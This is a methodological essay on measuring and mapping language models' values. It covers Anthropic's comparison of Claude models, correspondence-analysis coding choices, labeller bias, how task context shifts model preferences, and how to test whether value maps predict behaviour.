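The 0.07 follows from the other two figures, because three samples of equal size must average zero. It would place Opus 4.6 slightly further towards rigour than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic's text gives the opposite order. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

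Opus 4.7 is much further from Opus 4.6 on caution and depth than Sonnet 4.6 is. On warmth, the two Opus models are close together and Sonnet 4.6 is further away. With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of each average is only about 0.003, so chance can't explain these gaps. But the gaps are small compared with the differences between conversations. Averaging the squared positions gives an eta-squared, the share of variance explained by which model is responding, of about 3% for caution, 1.5% for warmth and 3% for depth. If positions are roughly normal, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is further towards caution than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time.

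Each row of this table is a conversation, so the axes describe how Claude's conversations differ from one another. The models are averages placed on those axes afterwards. With only three models, there are at most two independent dimensions along which they can differ. Finding the dimensions on which models differ would require conversations from dozens of models on comparable requests, with one row of average shares per model.

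Comparing languages is also difficult because different people write in each one. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. The controls remove differences in task, topic and expressed values, but not in how politely people write, which a model may imitate.

### Counting presences or coding both states

Anthropic's post calls its method "dimensionality reduction" and leaves the details to an appendix. One of its charts positions each value by its contribution relative to the average. Analysts often make this comparison in correspondence analysis, but they can also calculate contributions in PCA, so the chart doesn't show which method Anthropic used.

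Correspondence analysis would suit such a table, because every entry is 0 or 1 and the method needs only non-negative numbers and a meaningful total for each row. But the researcher has to choose between counting only the values that are present and using multiple correspondence analysis (MCA), which gives each value one column for "present" and another for "absent".

Suppose there are four values, each present in half of the conversations. If only presences are counted, correspondence analysis divides each conversation's row by the number of values in it. A conversation with warmth and encouragement becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0. A conversation with all four values becomes 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, which is the average row, so it lies at the centre of the map. A conversation with none can't appear on the map, because its total is zero. If absences are coded as well, conversations with all four values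 and conversations with none lie on opposite sides of the map, as far apart as two rows can be. An axis may then separate conversations with many values from those with few. Long replies probably get labelled with more values, so this axis could largely reflect length, much as an axis in a questionnaire can reflect a tendency to agree with every item.

Absence also means different things in the two kinds of data. A model that answers "no" in a questionnaire was asked about the value, but a reply about naming a company may lack compassion because nothing called for it. It therefore seems better to count only the values present in labelled conversations, and to code both presence and absence in questionnaires. The disadvantage of counting only presences is that conversations with very few labels become extreme. If a conversation has one label and that value makes up 0.1% of all labels, its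 squared distance from the centre is 1/0.001 − 1, or 999. Its single label gives it little mass, but many such conversations can still produce an axis, so it makes sense to merge rare values first. A researcher can then run the analysis with both codings and treat any axis that correlates strongly with the number of labels as a habit.

### When a Claude model does the labelling

According to The Decoder, Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so it labelled its own conversations and those of two closely related models. This would distort the comparison if Sonnet 4.6 detected warmth more readily in its own phrasing than in Opus 4.7's. The labelling could also create part of an axis by itself. Four of the strongest values at the warm end are positive framing, warmth, positivity and encouragement, which are near-synonyms, so a labeller that marks one will tend to mark the others regardless of the reply.

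Anthropic checked some labels by hand and tested the labeller on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The earlier *Values in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2025) reports that human reviewers found the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time. That figure is for a different set of labels, and it doesn't measure how often the labeller missed a value, which also needs checking when a table records absences as well as presences.

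Anthropic notes that its staff and users also see Sonnet 4.6 as warm and Opus 4.7 as inclined to hedge. This match provides only limited support, because these impressions were known before the study and come partly from Anthropic itself. Blind human ratings are worth the expense, as Contreras's data show. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports had a correlation of 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so the questionnaire would have appeared to work if only language models had been the judges.

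### The task changes the preference

Even a good measure of what a model does in one setting may not predict what it does in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options more than 1.2 million times. The models chose either in response to a bare question or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

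Some of the pairs were countries, and the model chose, for example, which had the more interesting culture. Changing the task significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. These are counts of significant results, not effect sizes, but a gap this large suggests that the usual robustness checks miss the bigger source of variation.

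Other pairs came from a list of 50 outcomes, such as a death averted, a sum of money or a nuclear war. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, as expected for a list that ranges from a gift of one dollar to nuclear war. The order varied more within themes. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

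Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five tasks' exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest. Comparing only the extremes exaggerates the typical change, but the average ratio between any two tasks was still 1.55, which is a large change in the value a model supposedly places on a life.

All five models favoured poorer countries more in the video script, and richer ones more in the bare question, than they did on average. This shared shift would not distort a map of the models' relative positions, but an exploratory part of the study suggests that the order of models also changes between settings. Nine models wrote texts on 100 topics in the five settings, and the team ranked the models by the emotions and personality traits in their texts. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between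 rankings, averaged 0.66, which for five rankings corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. But the models' scores were very close together, so some of the reordering may come from near-ties.

A model writing a video script may be partly playing a role, since the script expresses the user's views. Trhlik and colleagues chose tasks that don't tell the model to be someone else, but they concede that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. Either way, the bare questionnaire is one setting among several, and answers from other settings can go into the value space as supplementary points, like answers in other languages.

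### A test of prediction

A map helps predict what models do only if it predicts better than facts anyone can look up, such as a model's developer and size. Testing this requires data on how models behave on the same themes in a different format. Pourdavood presented 55 World Values Survey questions to Claude Sonnet both directly and as realistic requests for advice. Researchers could repeat this with many models, build the map from the direct answers, and test how well it predicts the advice.

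If the conduct consists of choices between fixed options, the map itself gives a prediction:

predicted share = f × (1 + the sum of xy/√λ over the axes)

Here f is the share of models that chose the option, x is the model's coordinate and y is the option's. In the eight-model example, model 1 lies at 0.816 on axis 1 and "yes" to A lies at 0.866, so the prediction is 0.5 × (1 + 0.816 × 0.866/0.707), or 1, which is correct. For model 4, the first two axes predict 0.5, because its answer to A depends on axis 3. For an option from a new scenario, the transition formula, including the division by √λ, gives y from the positions of the models that chose it. The prediction formula then amounts to an ordinary linear regression of the choice on the axes. The researcher must leave the model being predicted out of both steps and add it to the finished map as a supplementary point.

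If people rate free text instead, the researcher regresses the ratings on the models' positions. In both cases, the measure of success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the average)

with the average taken from the other models. Suppose the squared deviations add up to 10, and the squared errors to 7 with developer and size alone and to 6 when the map's axes are included. R² then rises from 0.30 to 0.40, and the difference is what the map adds.

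The baseline makes two versions of the test necessary, because a developer's name doesn't help predict how the first model from a new company will behave.

| Left out | Baseline | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Average conduct of the developer's other models, and size | Does the map add anything to knowing who made the model? |
| All models from one developer | Size | Does the map work for a developer it has never included? |

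The first version needs developers with several models each. In Contreras's sample, 13 of the 25 models are the only one from their developer. Many companies don't publish model sizes, so a rough grouping into small, medium and large may be necessary. The baseline could be weak, since Contreras found no significant relationship between self-reports and region, architecture or size. But those comparisons involved small groups, and conduct may depend on the developer more than self-descriptions do.

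Unreliable ratings limit how well any predictor can match conduct. If the ratings of conduct have a reliability of 0.31, as for verbosity, even a perfect map could reach an R² of only about 0.31. Contreras's models had a median of 37 human ratings each. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising the reliability from 0.31 to 0.80 would take about nine times as many, or about 330 per model. They would need to cover many more than 20 requests, because extra ratings of the same replies don't measure how a model behaves on other requests.

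With about 50 models, the regression can include only two or three axes, and the researcher should choose them before seeing the conduct data. Shuffling the map positions among models from the same developer shows how much improvement chance alone would produce. The researcher can also test whether an axis predicts something it should have nothing to do with. For example, an axis named "concern for animals" should predict advice about meat and animal testing, but if it predicts reply length just as well, the name is probably wrong.
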